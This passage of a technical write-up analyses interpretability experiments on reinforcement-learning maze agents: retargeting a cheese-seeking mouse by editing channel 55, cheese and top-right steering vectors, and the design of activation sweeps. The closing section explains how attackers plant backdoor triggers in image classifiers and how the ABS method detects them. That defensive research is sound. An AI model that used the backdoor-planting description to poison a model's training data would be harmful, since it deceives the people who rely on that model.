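and chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in 10¹⁷ experiments. Even if all 20 missing mazes were ones that only the original solved, the statistic would still be 49.

The choice between versions of the test matters only when few mazes are discordant. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions and favoured the standard and mid-p versions over the exact test, which is too conservative. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result. If an edit gained nine mazes and lost two, the exact test would give a p-value of 0.065 and the mid-p test 0.039, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold.

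Pairing also makes the estimate of the gain more precise. If we count the missing mazes as ties, the standard error of the 12-point gain is 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.2 if each agent had run in its own 1,000 random mazes. With this many mazes, the gain would be clear either way. With only 100, the standard errors would be 4.2 with pairing and 7.0 without, and only the paired comparison would detect the gain reliably.

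Pairing reduces the variance here to about 36% of the unpaired figure, but it doesn't always help this much. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared vision models' accuracy on original and altered pictures, and found a ratio of paired to unpaired variance of about a third for digital corruptions but 0.87 on one of its other sets. The ratio approached 1 when the alteration was so extreme that correctness on the altered pictures hardly varied. The same would happen in mazes where one agent almost always fails, which is another reason to avoid the 25-by-25 mazes.

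If the agents sample their moves, some of the 192 discordant mazes are due to chance, because even the unedited agent could succeed on one run and fail on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of test items. Averaging repeated runs reduces the sampling noise, but only more items can reduce the noise from item choice. On a set of 164 programming problems for language models, pairing lowered the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and averaging repeated answers as well lowered it to between 2 and 4. For the maze agent, averaging repeated rollouts in each maze would also reduce the sampling noise, and the exact calculation from the action probabilities would eliminate it.

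### What the gain shows

The experiment shows that zeroing channel 121 changes where the agent ends up, and that the original agent would do better without it in mazes of this kind. johny-b concludes more specifically that high values in the channel make the mouse go up. This is likely, because the sum closely tracks the mouse's direction, but the rollouts recorded only whether the mouse reached the cheese. Comparing the probability of "up" at each square with and without the edit would test the claim directly.

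The gain may have nothing to do with the information in the channel. The mouse and the cheese are both at the bottom of the maze, and going up often leads towards the wrong corner. Anything that made the agent go up less often might therefore help, even if it was unrelated to how the agent chooses its target. The experiment would then show only that the agent goes up too often in these mazes, which we already knew from its habit of heading for the top right.

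Trim and Grayston provide some evidence that the agent's preference for "up" depends on the route. In a maze without cheese, it went up with a probability of over 80%. When it could go either up or left, and left led towards the top-right corner, it went left with a probability of 96%. If channel 121 follows the route in the same way, it should be most active where up leads to the corner, and zeroing it should help more than making the agent generally less likely to go up. But each result comes from a single maze, and neither test involved editing the channel.

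To test whether the gain comes only from a weaker tendency to go up, an experimenter could leave channel 121 intact and weaken that tendency uniformly. At every step, the experimenter would multiply the probability of "up" by a constant and rescale the five probabilities so that they add up to 1. The constant should lower the average probability of "up" by as much as zeroing the channel does. This agent would then run in the same 1,000 mazes for another paired comparison. If it also reached the cheese about 52% of the time, weakening "up" would be enough to explain the gain. If it did clearly worse than the agent with the zeroed channel, the gain would depend on where in the maze channel 121 is active.

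## Redirecting a maze agent by setting one activation

Zeroing channel 121 changed how often the mouse reached the cheese, but it didn't let the experimenter choose where the mouse went. Mini and colleagues could sometimes choose the destination by setting a single activation in a channel halfway through the network.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The team began the search by recording the whole layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze, and Grietzer looked through the channels that differed. Channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere, and the positive patch moved when the cheese did. In an online account published before the paper, the team put the positive values at around 0.6 and the negative ones at around −0.2.

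The team then inspected all 128 channels by eye and picked eleven that followed the cheese in this way: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. They used no numerical threshold, so someone else might have picked different channels. A more repeatable method would be to move the cheese through every open square of many mazes and record how often each channel's highest activation coincides with it. The scores would also show whether there is a clear gap between these eleven channels and the other 117, or whether tracking declines gradually across the channels.

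Grietzer also zeroed channel 55 in dozens of mazes. This slightly but reliably weakened the agent's tendency to go to the cheese and had no other obvious effect. We would expect a small effect if ten other channels carry much the same information.

### The edit

To send the mouse to a chosen square of the 25-by-25 game grid, the experimenter scales the square's row and column to the 16-by-16 grid of channel 55 and sets the channel's activation at the resulting position to +5.5. The experimenter leaves the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged, runs the rest of the forward pass as usual, and repeats the edit after every move.

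For example, the square in row 4, column 20, counting from zero, has its centre at (4.5, 20.5) on the game grid. Multiplying both coordinates by 16/25 gives (2.88, 13.12), so the edit goes at row 2, column 13 of the channel. Some neighbouring squares share an activation, because there are 625 squares and only 256 activations. Parallel corridors are at least two squares apart, which is 1.28 positions on the channel's grid, so they never share one.

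The team tuned the value 5.5 by hand on one maze, and it is about nine times channel 55's normal activation at the cheese. If the maze contains cheese, the edited channel has two peaks, a natural one at the cheese and a much higher one at the target. The mouse often walks past the cheese to the target, but in some mazes it ignores the target, just as the unedited agent sometimes ignores the cheese.

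A three-by-three convolution passes information only one position in each direction, but several layers follow the edit, and one of them shrinks the grid. Through these layers, the edited value can influence positions up to about twelve away on the 16-by-16 grid. The fully connected layer after that combines all positions, so a single activation can affect the mouse's moves anywhere in the maze, even far from the target.

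Overwriting the whole channel, with 5.6 at the target and −0.2 everywhere else, drew the mouse to the target about as readily as before. It also made the mouse slightly less drawn to the real cheese, whose peak it erased. The exact pattern of negative values therefore seems to matter little. Setting one activation in channel 88 had a similar effect to the edit in channel 55, while channel 42 seemed to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

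*how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later work, misleadingly says the cheese channels "could be selectively ablated to retarget the network". In the original paper, Mini and colleagues set the channels to chosen values or resampled them from other mazes, and both methods supply a new location. Ablation in the usual sense only removes the old one. When Grietzer zeroed channel 55, the mouse's tendency to go to the cheese weakened, but the mouse wasn't directed to any particular place.

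### How often the mouse can reach a chosen square

To measure how well the edit works, Mini and colleagues took 100 mazes and removed the cheese so that it couldn't compete with the edit. They targeted each open square and calculated the normalized path probability, which is the geometric average of the action probabilities along the direct path from the start to that square. They also tested two edits that changed several channels at once, and compared all the edits with two baselines, leaving the network unedited and placing real cheese on the target square.

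| What marks the target | Value in each channel | Sum of the inserted values | Average on 13-by-13 mazes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Channel 55 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.647 |
| Channels 8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113 | 2.3 | 16.1 | Not given |
| All eleven channels | 1.0 | 11.0 | 0.695 |
| Real cheese | No edit | No edit | Not given, but the highest |

The seven-channel edit came between the other two in the team's plot. All three edits do much better than a mouse choosing at random among its five actions, which would score 0.2 on every path. But the unedited agent would also beat 0.2 on many squares, because its usual route to the top right passes through or near them. Without the unedited agent's average on 13-by-13 mazes, we can't tell how much of the 0.647 comes from the edit.

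The difference between 0.647 and 0.695 compounds over a path. If every step of a ten-step path had the average probability, the mouse would follow the whole path 0.647¹⁰ = 1.3% of the time with the first edit and 0.695¹⁰ = 2.6% of the time, about twice as often, with the second, which edits all eleven channels.

These percentages are only illustrative, because the averages combine easy squares with nearly impossible ones. Suppose all paths have ten steps, and half the squares have a path probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.304. The average is still 0.647, but the mouse would follow the path to an easy square 90% of the time and the path to a hard one almost never, which makes about 45% overall. For ten-step paths, 1.3% is the lowest overall rate possible with an average of 0.647.

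These averages may also be based on few mazes. Mazes come in twelve sizes, from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25, so if all sizes were equally common, a sample of 100 would contain only about eight 13-by-13 mazes.

### Why squares off the usual route resist

The edit works best for squares on or near the path from the start to the top-right corner. With the seven-channel edit, the average path probability fell from about 0.9 for targets on that path to below 0.3 for targets 25 steps from it. The edit still made targets at every distance more reachable than they were without it, but usually not enough to take the mouse to the distant ones.

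One reason is that the edit leaves the agent's habit of heading for the top right in place. To reach a square off the usual route, the mouse has to act against this habit at the fork and at each step after it. Suppose a path has 20 steps, and the edited agent takes each step along the usual route with probability 0.95 and each step away from it with probability 0.4. With two steps off the route, the normalized path probability is 0.95^0.9 × 0.4^0.1 = 0.87, and with ten it is 0.62. The score falls as more of the path lies off the usual route, even though the edit is equally strong at every step.

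The signal itself may also be weaker in some places. The earlier regression and resampling results both suggest that cheese attracts this agent less when it is far from the corner. A reader of the team's online account found it odd that distance from the corner mattered so much, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. The fully connected layer could explain the effect, because it has separate weights for every position. Training never required those weights to turn a signal from cheese outside the top-right region into moves towards the cheese.

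An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by choosing targets that are equally far from the usual route but at different distances from the corner. If only the habit matters, the targets should be about equally hard to reach.

Average path probability also falls as mazes get larger. Turner, who supervised the project, had earlier formed the opposite impression, that the agent is harder to retarget in small mazes. Both could be right. In a small maze, every square is close to the usual route, so the mouse can reach most of them easily even without the edit. Path probabilities are therefore high, but the edit does little to raise them.

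### One large value or several small ones

The single-channel edit inserts a value more than five times as large as the eleven-channel edit does, but works less well. A larger value wouldn't make it work better, because Mini and colleagues had already tuned both edits to work as well as possible. The sum of the inserted values doesn't explain the difference either, since the seven-channel edit has the highest sum but works second best.

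A likely explanation is that later layers use the channels separately and limit how much each can contribute. A single ReLU has no upper limit, but a combination of two can have one. For example, ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as a does, then stays at 1. If each of the eleven channels fed its own such pair, setting them all to 1.0 would contribute 11 to the score for a move, while setting one to 5.5 would contribute 1. The real network must be less extreme, because the two edits differ by much less than this.

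A value of 5.5 is also far outside the channel's natural range, and it reaches every unit that takes input from channel 55, including any that have nothing to do with the cheese. Beyond some point, this disruption could cancel out the benefit of a stronger signal. Eleven values of 1.0 are closer to the activations the cheese produces.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also tracks the cheese outside these eleven channels. That may be so, but the difference could also arise because the edit only roughly imitates cheese. It changes one position in each channel and inserts the same value in all of them, whereas real cheese produces a patch of activity with a different shape and height in each. An experimenter could check by copying only the eleven channels from a run with cheese at the target into a run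 without it. If the mouse then went to the target as readily as it goes to real cheese, other channels would not be needed to explain the difference. If it did not, the rest of the signal would have to be in the other 117 channels, since everything the later layers receive passes through this layer.

### Adding and subtracting whole-layer differences

The team's first method used all 128 channels at once. The cheese vector is the difference that the cheese makes to the layer when the mouse is at its starting square:

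V = A(maze with cheese) − A(same maze without cheese)

At every later step, the experimenter replaces all 32,768 of the layer's activations, A, with A + αV. Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector V, and setting it to +1 adds it.

At the starting square, subtracting V gives exactly the activations the agent would have without cheese, so the result there is guaranteed by construction. Once the agent moves, its activations change while V stays the same, so its behavior at the decision square is a real test of the subtraction.

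Mini and colleagues ran this test in 100 mazes, and subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of heading for the cheese. According to the team's online account, the median fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the agent's moves incoherent, so disturbing the whole layer does not by itself explain the result.

Adding the cheese vector made almost no difference, even though the agent's probability of going for the cheese had room to rise. A fall from 0.81 to 0.03 lowers the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by about 4.9. Raising them by the same amount would take the probability from 0.81 to 0.998. The 0.81 and 0.03 are medians, so the calculation is rough, but an effect of that size would have been obvious.

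The top-right vector behaves the other way round. To compute it, Turner opened a corridor to the extreme top-right square of a maze, recorded the activations at the start and subtracted those for the original maze. (The formula in the paper's main text reverses the two mazes, but the paper's appendix agrees with Turner.) Adding this vector drew the mouse to the top-right corner, even in mazes where it would normally stop short. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to go there.

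Turner could not explain either result. The team had first thought the cheese vector represented a general desire for cheese, but then adding it should have made the agent seek cheese more strongly. Grietzer suggested instead that the vector carries the information that cheese is at a particular place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese from the network, while adding it would only repeat information the network already had.

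Several observations fit this suggestion. A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position. In two of the mazes the team examined closely, subtracting the vector had the same effect on the agent's moves as removing the cheese from the picture. In a third the effects differed, so the two interventions are only approximately equivalent.

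The same idea could explain the top-right vector. An ordinary maze has no corridor to the extreme corner, so adding the vector introduces something new, while subtracting it has nothing to remove. The ReLU at the start of the next residual block may also contribute, because lowering an activation that is already negative doesn't change the input to that block's convolutions. Turner also found that a vector from a very small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger one. The game centres small mazes in the grid and surrounds them with walls, so the top-right corner of a tiny maze lies near the middle of the picture. The vector therefore seems to mark a place in the picture rather than corners in general.

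An experimenter could test this by computing the cheese vector, removing the cheese and adding the vector at every step. If this is right, the mouse should head for the empty square where the cheese had been.

The asymmetry is also compatible with the success of the 5.5 edit. When the maze contains cheese, all eleven channels already peak at its position, and doubling them adds little. The edit to channel 55 creates a peak where the other ten channels have none, which may be why it needs such a large value.

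Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, each with the cheese placed in a different region. Subtracting the vector worked in every network that ever went out of its way for cheese, though there was little evidence for the one trained with cheese in the top-right 2 by 2 squares, which rarely did. In the 6-by-6 network, adding the vector did make the mouse more attracted to the cheese in the one maze that Turner describes. Whether addition fails may therefore depend on how strongly a network already responds to cheese.

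Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. Unlike the edit to channel 55, neither vector lets the experimenter freely choose a new destination, even though each can change every activation in the layer.

### Goal or belief

Mini and colleagues call what they found goal representations. When the team first published the results online, a commenter asked why they regarded channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese rather than its belief about where the cheese is. The commenter thought the second interpretation at least as likely, because the agent's belief is what one would most expect to change when somebody moves the cheese.

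One of the team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the agent to a place, which tracks the cheese's location if there is any cheese. On this definition, changing the agent's estimate of the cheese's location also changes its motivation. They added that any motivation must consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation individually. A further reply was that the channels do more than represent a location, because different channels seem to start computations that favour going to the cheese under slightly different conditions.

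The reader accepted that motivation must reduce to simple parts but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. Such an agent might make complicated plans, and its response to a false belief would be hard to predict. The reader preferred to reserve the word "values" for parts of an agent, if any exist, that would allow reliable control. The team member agreed that this kind of edit would probably not scale, and was more interested in what it could reveal about how training forms motivations.

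This disagreement is partly about words, since both sides accept that the channel tracks the cheese and that changing it changes where the mouse goes. The factual question is whether the tendency to approach the cheese is in the channel or in the later weights that use it. The evidence so far favours the later weights. Subtracting the cheese vector usually has much the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding it doesn't strengthen the agent's tendency to approach the cheese. We would expect both results if the layer carries the cheese's location and later layers turn that location into moves.

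It is hard to tell whether channel 55 represents a goal or just the cheese's location, because this agent was only trained to approach cheese. An experimenter could briefly retrain the network to avoid cheese, then repeat the edit. If channel 55 still followed the cheese, but setting an activation to 5.5 now drove the mouse away from that spot, the channel would carry only the location, and the later weights would determine whether the mouse approached it. If the channel stopped following the cheese, or followed some new target instead, it would look more like a goal.

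Besides action probabilities, the network outputs an estimate of future reward, which PPO uses during training. This estimate could be used to test whether channel 55 encodes a belief about the cheese's location, without retraining the network. Moving real cheese closer to the mouse should raise the estimate. If moving the peak in channel 55 closer also raises it, then the network uses the channel's location for more than choosing moves, as it would use a belief. The Heist agent allows another test because its maze contains several objects. A channel that encodes beliefs should track a key whether or not the agent is heading for it, while a channel that encodes the current goal should respond only to the key that comes next.

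*Searching for Goals* looked for goals in a different kind of agent, a transformer with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a game of gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. It trained linear probes to predict which of several plausible goals the agent was pursuing. The probes predicted goals well from the agent's activations, but equally well from the raw observations, because a player's surroundings and possessions usually make it clear what to do next. Steering the agent with the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals.

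This standard is too strict for the maze agent. By this standard, channel 55 would not count as a goal either, since the picture shows where the cheese is. The agent has no memory, so everything it computes depends only on the current picture, and a powerful enough probe on the picture could predict any of its activations. For an agent like this, only interventions can show whether something works as a goal.

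Changing the Craftax agent's weights worked better than changing its activations. The same study retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to earn as much of the new reward as the retrained copy. This suggests that, at least in this agent, what it pursues depends on how the weights respond to information about its surroundings, although the transplant may only have strengthened simple habits the agent already had.

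If the maze agent works in the same way, the edit to channel 55 can only change which place the mouse approaches, because the later layers already turn a cheese signal into an approach. It couldn't make the mouse avoid something.

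## Designing a sweep over activation values

Zeroing channel 55 changed the mouse's behaviour only slightly, while setting one of its activations to 5.5 often redirected the mouse. A channel can therefore look more or less important depending on the value the experimenter inserts. A sweep repeats the same intervention over a range of values and records the effect of each.

### What two values miss

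Zeroing a channel compares the network's output at only two values, the normal one and zero. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, use this comparison to draw a heatmap of the parts of a picture that matter for a class. The method is still in use. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared such heatmaps with records of where people look, and they give the weight of channel k as

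α_k = (z − z_k) / z

where z is the score for the class and z_k is the score after zeroing the channel. To make the heatmap, the method multiplies each channel's grid by its weight, adds up the results, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. Stefani and colleagues describe the weight as standing in for a slope, measured over the whole distance from the normal value to zero instead of at a single point.

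That is a reasonable way to estimate how much a channel contributed to one prediction, but it doesn't show what effect other values would have. Here are the class scores for four made-up channels, each with a normal value of 6.

| Effect of the channel | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 (normal) | 8 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady increase | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Threshold | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
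| Saturation | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reversal | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 | −1 |

All four channels get the same weight, (5 − 2) / 5 = 0.6. But raising the score requires increasing the first channel or decreasing the fourth, and changing the other two can't raise it. A fifth channel with scores of 5, 8, 8, 5, 2 and 2 would get a weight of 0 and look irrelevant, although changing its value can move the score by 3 in either direction.

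Curves like these are normal in networks with ReLUs. In *ABS*, a method for finding hidden behaviour in classifiers, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) analysed the effect of varying one activation x while the rest of its layer stays fixed. A unit in the next layer computes ReLU(w · x + c), where w is its weight on x and c is the contribution of everything else. If w is 0.5 and c is −2, the unit outputs 0 until x reaches 4 and then rises in a straight line. Later layers add up such pieces and apply more ReLUs, so the final score is a continuous curve made of straight segments, which can bend wherever a later unit switches on or off.

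Three ReLUs are enough to make a narrow peak. For example,

ReLU(x − 60) − 2 · ReLU(x − 70) + ReLU(x − 80)

is 0 up to 60, rises to 10 at 70, and is 0 again from 80 onwards. A sweep over 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 would give 0 every time. To be sure of catching a peak, the spacing between values has to be smaller than the peak's width.

Calculating every bend exactly is possible but can be slow, because a network with N units in each layer may have on the order of N^k bends after k layers. Liu and colleagues found that it took hours on a complex network such as a ResNet, so they sampled values instead.

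### A procedure for a sweep

A sweep of one channel could go as follows:

1. Record the channel's natural range. Run the network on a large number of ordinary inputs and note both the values at the position to be edited and the channel's highest and lowest value on each input.
2. Choose a grid of values that is dense inside this range and extends past both ends. For a channel that ranges from 0 to 6, one could use 13 values in steps of 0.5, then add four more on each side at distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 from the end. That makes 21 values.
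3. Fix the position of the edit. If the position changes along with the value, either could be responsible for the effect.
4. Split the inputs into two sets. Choose the best value on one set and measure its effect on the other.
5. Run the same sweep in randomly chosen channels and at randomly chosen positions.
6. At every value, record general competence as well as the target effect. For an agent, this could be the share of rollouts that reach no object and the number of steps the others take.
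7. Publish the whole curve with the natural range marked on it, including the values that did nothing.

The spacing can also adapt to the results. Liu and colleagues start from the activation's current value and work outwards in both directions. If three neighbouring points do not lie roughly on a straight line, they add more points between them. When the slope stops changing at the upper end, they take larger and larger steps to confirm that it stays constant, then stop. This works well for a classifier's score, which has no random noise. A fixed grid is safer for an agent's success rate, because the rate is noisy and three points will rarely line up even if the true curve is straight.

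Pooling all of a channel's activations makes it easy to misjudge the channel's natural range. A 16-by-16 channel has 256 activations in each forward pass, so a value above the pooled 99.9th percentile still occurs about once every four passes. If the channel peaks only at the cheese's position, about a quarter of its ordinary peaks lie above that percentile. Comparing the inserted value with the channel's highest activation on each input avoids this problem.

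Control channels need values scaled to their own ranges. An activation of 5.5 is about nine times the usual peak in channel 55 but could be ordinary in another channel, so a fair control would insert nine times that channel's usual peak. Repeating the edit at control positions tests whether the channel marks a place, which it does if the mouse's destination moves with the edit. If the mouse goes to the same object wherever the edit is, the value must affect its choice in some other way.

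### Costs and chance results

Sweeping 32 channels, the number in the layer of the Heist agent discussed below, over 21 values in 50 mazes takes

32 × 21 × 50 = 33,600 rollouts

with one position edited in each maze. If a rollout lasts 50 steps, that is 1.68 million forward passes, or about 0.2% of the steps the agent trained on. Repeating the sweep at two random positions would triple the cost. The maze agent's edited layer is much larger, and sweeping all 256 positions in each of its 128 channels would take 34 million rollouts. A cheaper first pass would record only the action probabilities at the fork, which takes one forward pass per maze and value.

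A bigger problem is that the sweep makes 32 × 21 = 672 comparisons, one for each combination of channel and value. If none of them had an effect, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 34 positive results by chance. These false positives may also cluster, because neighbouring values have similar effects and are tested on the same mazes. Three neighbouring values that each pass the test are therefore weaker evidence than three independent results.

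The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. In a paired comparison with the unedited agent, an exact test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if at least six mazes change outcome, all in the same direction. With the corrected threshold of 0.05 / 672, or about 0.00007, at least 15 mazes must change. An edit that reliably helps in a fifth of all mazes would usually fail this test, since it would change only about ten of the 50.

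Splitting the mazes is usually better. The experimenter can use the first 50 to pick the best value for each channel, then test only those 32 values on 50 new mazes. This adds 1,600 rollouts, plus 50 with no edit for comparison. Splitting reduces the expected number of chance results at the 5% level from 34 to 1.6. Even with a Bonferroni correction, 11 changed mazes are enough for significance.

A statistically significant effect is weak evidence of what a channel does, because a large enough value in almost any channel will change an agent's behaviour somehow. The sweeps in random channels are needed to show whether the chosen channel is unusual.

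### Choosing a value on one set and testing it on another

The highest success rate measured in a sweep tends to be above the true rate for that activation value. Suppose the true success rate is 50% at all 21 values. With 50 mazes per value, the measured rates have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 21 measured rates will be about 63% on average, but testing the same value on new mazes would give about 50%.

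Mini and colleagues hand-tuned the 5.5 edit on a single maze but report its average over a set of 13-by-13 mazes, so the tuning probably did little to inflate that average. More likely, some other value would have worked better. They don't say which mazes they used to tune the eleven-channel edit. If those included the test mazes, its average is a little too high.

They also tried other multiples of the cheese and top-right vectors, but found that these made no appreciable difference and that simply adding or subtracting the vector worked best. For the cheese vector, this fits Grietzer's explanation, because once subtracting the vector has hidden the cheese, subtracting more of it can't hide the cheese further. A full curve of effect against multiple would show whether the effect levels off there.

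In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained small fully connected networks to cross a gridworld by either of two routes, then looked for a vector that would make the agent prefer one. They used one set of data to construct the vector, a second to choose its strength and a third to measure the result. They also tuned the strength of a random vector in the same way, which matters because an untuned control is easy to beat.

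| Edit | Takes the upper route | Average path length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43% | 4.36 steps |
| Random vector | 45% | 4.36 steps |
| Fitted vector | 82% | 4.54 steps |

The path length shows that the fitted vector changed the agent's preference without much harm to its navigation. These vectors changed whole layers, so the experiment is a good example of how to run a sweep but provides no evidence about single channels.

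Poupart and colleagues also describe a way to choose a strength without looking at the target behaviour. They fix how far the edit may move the agent's action probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities don't change. For small edits, the divergence grows with the square of the strength α:

KL ≈ ½ · c · α²

The constant c depends on the edit, and a very weak test edit is enough to estimate it. If a strength of 0.001 gives a divergence of 0.000002, then c is 4. To reach a divergence of 0.1, the strength should be √(2 · 0.1 / 4), or about 0.22.

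This makes it possible to compare edits that disturb the agent equally. In a football game, Poupart and colleagues tried to make a team pass more. The team averaged 6 completed passes per match without edits, 29.8 with the fitted vector, and 5.6 with a random vector that had about the same divergence. The same method could equalise how much edits to different channels disturb the agent. But it relies on the curve staying smooth, so it will be unreliable for a channel with a threshold between the test edit and the final strength.

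### The Heist agent's activation levels

The maze agent has channels that follow the cheese, so the Heist agent might have separate channels for the blue, green and red keys and the gem.

To test this, the student who trained the Heist agent placed it at the base of a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. At every step, the student recorded the activations four times, once with each of the four objects in that place, so the agent's route was identical in all four recordings. The student then averaged each channel over all its positions and plotted this average over the rollout.

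The channels that varied most between objects responded to all four, but at different levels. Their curves rose and fell together but were shifted up or down depending on the object. The correlation between the curves for different objects averaged 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the deeper layer conv4a. The student concluded that the network reuses the same channels for all four objects instead of using a separate channel for each, and that the strength of the activation shows which object is the current target.

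The correlations alone don't support this, because they ignore constant shifts. For example, an 8-by-8 channel might respond to the mouse and, among the objects, only to blue keys, with an activation of 6 at the key's position. Replacing another object with a blue key would then raise the channel's average by 6 / 64, or about 0.09, throughout the rollout. The four curves would be perfectly correlated even though the channel specialises in one object. We should expect high correlations anyway, since the four pictures differ only in one small object.

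The better evidence is that single channels have several distinct levels. A recording with nothing at the end of the arm would strengthen this evidence by showing whether every object shifts the channel or only some do. Even then, the levels might reflect only the objects' appearance, because the keys have different colours and a channel that responds to colour will respond to them with different strengths. With only one object in the maze, the experiment can't show whether a channel responds to what the object looks like or to whether the agent is heading for it.

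### Clamping one position in the Heist agent

Recordings can't show whether the agent uses these levels, so the student also ran a sweep. In a maze with each of the four objects at the end of a different arm, the student clamped one position in one channel to a series of values and recorded which object the agent went to. In conv4a, different ranges of values in the same channel sent the agent to different objects.

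Most of the successful values were well beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that activation strength encodes the target.

A sweep can find ranges of values that send the agent to different objects even when the channel normally has nothing to do with the choice of object. As the channel's activation grows, it dominates the sums in the next layer, and later units switch on and off one after another. Each switch can change which action has the highest score. The agent may then go to one object at a value of 20 and another at 40, even if the channel never goes above 5 in normal play. In that case, the sweep would show how the later weights respond to extreme inputs. The student accepts that the successful clamps mostly exploit such responses.

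Some of the redirections could also be due to chance. Even if none of the 672 clamps had any effect, about 47 rollouts would end at another object or at none, assuming one rollout per clamp and that the agent's 93% preference for the blue key also held in this maze. But these rollouts would be scattered over all the values instead of forming separate ranges for different objects.

The value ranges might also correspond to the arms rather than to the objects in them. If each object stays in the same arm throughout the sweep, a clamp that sends the agent left looks the same as one that sends it to the key on the left. In a related experiment with larger clamped regions, the student moved the objects around, and the effect depended on the location rather than the object there. Repeating the single-position sweep with the objects in different arms would show whether the value ranges correspond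 to objects or to directions.

A more direct test would combine the two experiments. If a channel has a typical level for the green key, clamping it to that level should send the agent to the green key. We can't test this with the existing results, because the recordings are averages over a whole channel and the clamps change one position. In an 8-by-8 channel, the average rises by 0.5 whether all 64 activations rise by 0.5 or one rises by 32. Recording the activations at the object's position would make the recordings and clamps comparable.

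As it stands, the sweep shows that single channels can push the agent towards several objects, but it is weak evidence that the agent normally chooses its target this way. The student relies more on the experiments that clamp whole regions to zero, a value within the natural activation range.

### Repeating the sweep on sparse autoencoder latents

Alternatively, one channel may respond to several objects because the network has a separate feature for each object but spreads these features over the same channels. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate features mixed in this way. If the Heist agent had separate features, a sparse autoencoder should find one latent for the blue key, another for the green key and so on.

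The student trained five sparse autoencoders on each of conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many latents as the layer has channels. When the autoencoders' reconstructions replaced the layer's activations, the agent kept 102% of its performance for conv3a and 99.6% for conv4a. The student then repeated the single-position sweep on the latents. Individual latents again redirected the agent to several objects, depending on the value they were set to, and the student took this to confirm that the network reuses the same channels for different targets.

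This depends on whether the autoencoders separated anything. For a layer of 32 channels, the autoencoder has 128 latents. It could copy every channel using 64 of them, one for each channel's positive values and one for its negative values. Its reconstruction would then be perfect, and a sweep over its latents would give the same results as a sweep over the channels. The training penalty on active latents is supposed to discourage such copying, but the near-perfect reconstruction is consistent with it. Comparing each latent with the original channels would show whether it happened.

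The conv4a comparison also covers the 37 latents that redirected the agent most successfully. This selection favours latents that work for several objects over those that work for only one. Very large latent values produce very large channel activations, so this sweep has the same problem with extreme values as the first.

### Finding hidden triggers in classifiers

Extreme values are worth testing if some input can produce them. Liu and colleagues designed the Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) method to find backdoors, also called trojans. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding pictures with a small pattern, such as a yellow square, to the training data and labeling them all with one class. The trained classifier works normally on ordinary pictures but gives the attacker's class to almost any picture that has the pattern.

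Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron whose value is 20 on an ordinary picture. (In a convolutional layer, a neuron is one activation at one position.) The score for the attacker's class peaks sharply when the value is near 70, the level the pattern produces. A sweep can find this peak, but zeroing the neuron would miss it. Because the pattern has to work on every picture, the peak should appear whatever else the picture contains, so one picture per class is enough for the search.

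Ordinary neurons can also have peaks, so ABS filters the results:

1. For each neuron and class, measure how far the score rises from its normal value to the highest point of the curve.
2. Repeat this on pictures of the other classes and keep the smallest rise. A backdoor should work on all of them.
3. Subtract the second-highest class's rise from the highest. A neuron that raises two classes by 9 and 8 gets 1, while one that raises them by 8 and 1 gets 7. The first probably responds to a feature the two classes share.
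4. Take the ten neurons with the largest differences. For each, search for a small pattern that increases the neuron's activation while changing the rest of the layer as little as possible.
5. Add the pattern to pictures that played no part in the search, and count how many the classifier now assigns to the suspected class.

The fourth step, which the Heist sweep lacks, checks whether any input can push the neuron towards the value that had the effect. In one group of networks trained on CIFAR-10, the patterns increased activations by 102 times their original value in neurons that ABS judged to be part of a backdoor. For the other candidates, the largest increase was 7.6 times. They had looked suspicious in the sweep, but no pattern that ABS found could exploit them. The gap was smaller in a face-recognition network, at 26.3 times against 16.7.

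A similar search would work for the Heist agent. If no arrangement of walls, keys and locks brings a channel near the value that sends the agent to the green key, the agent can't be using that value to choose the green key in normal play.

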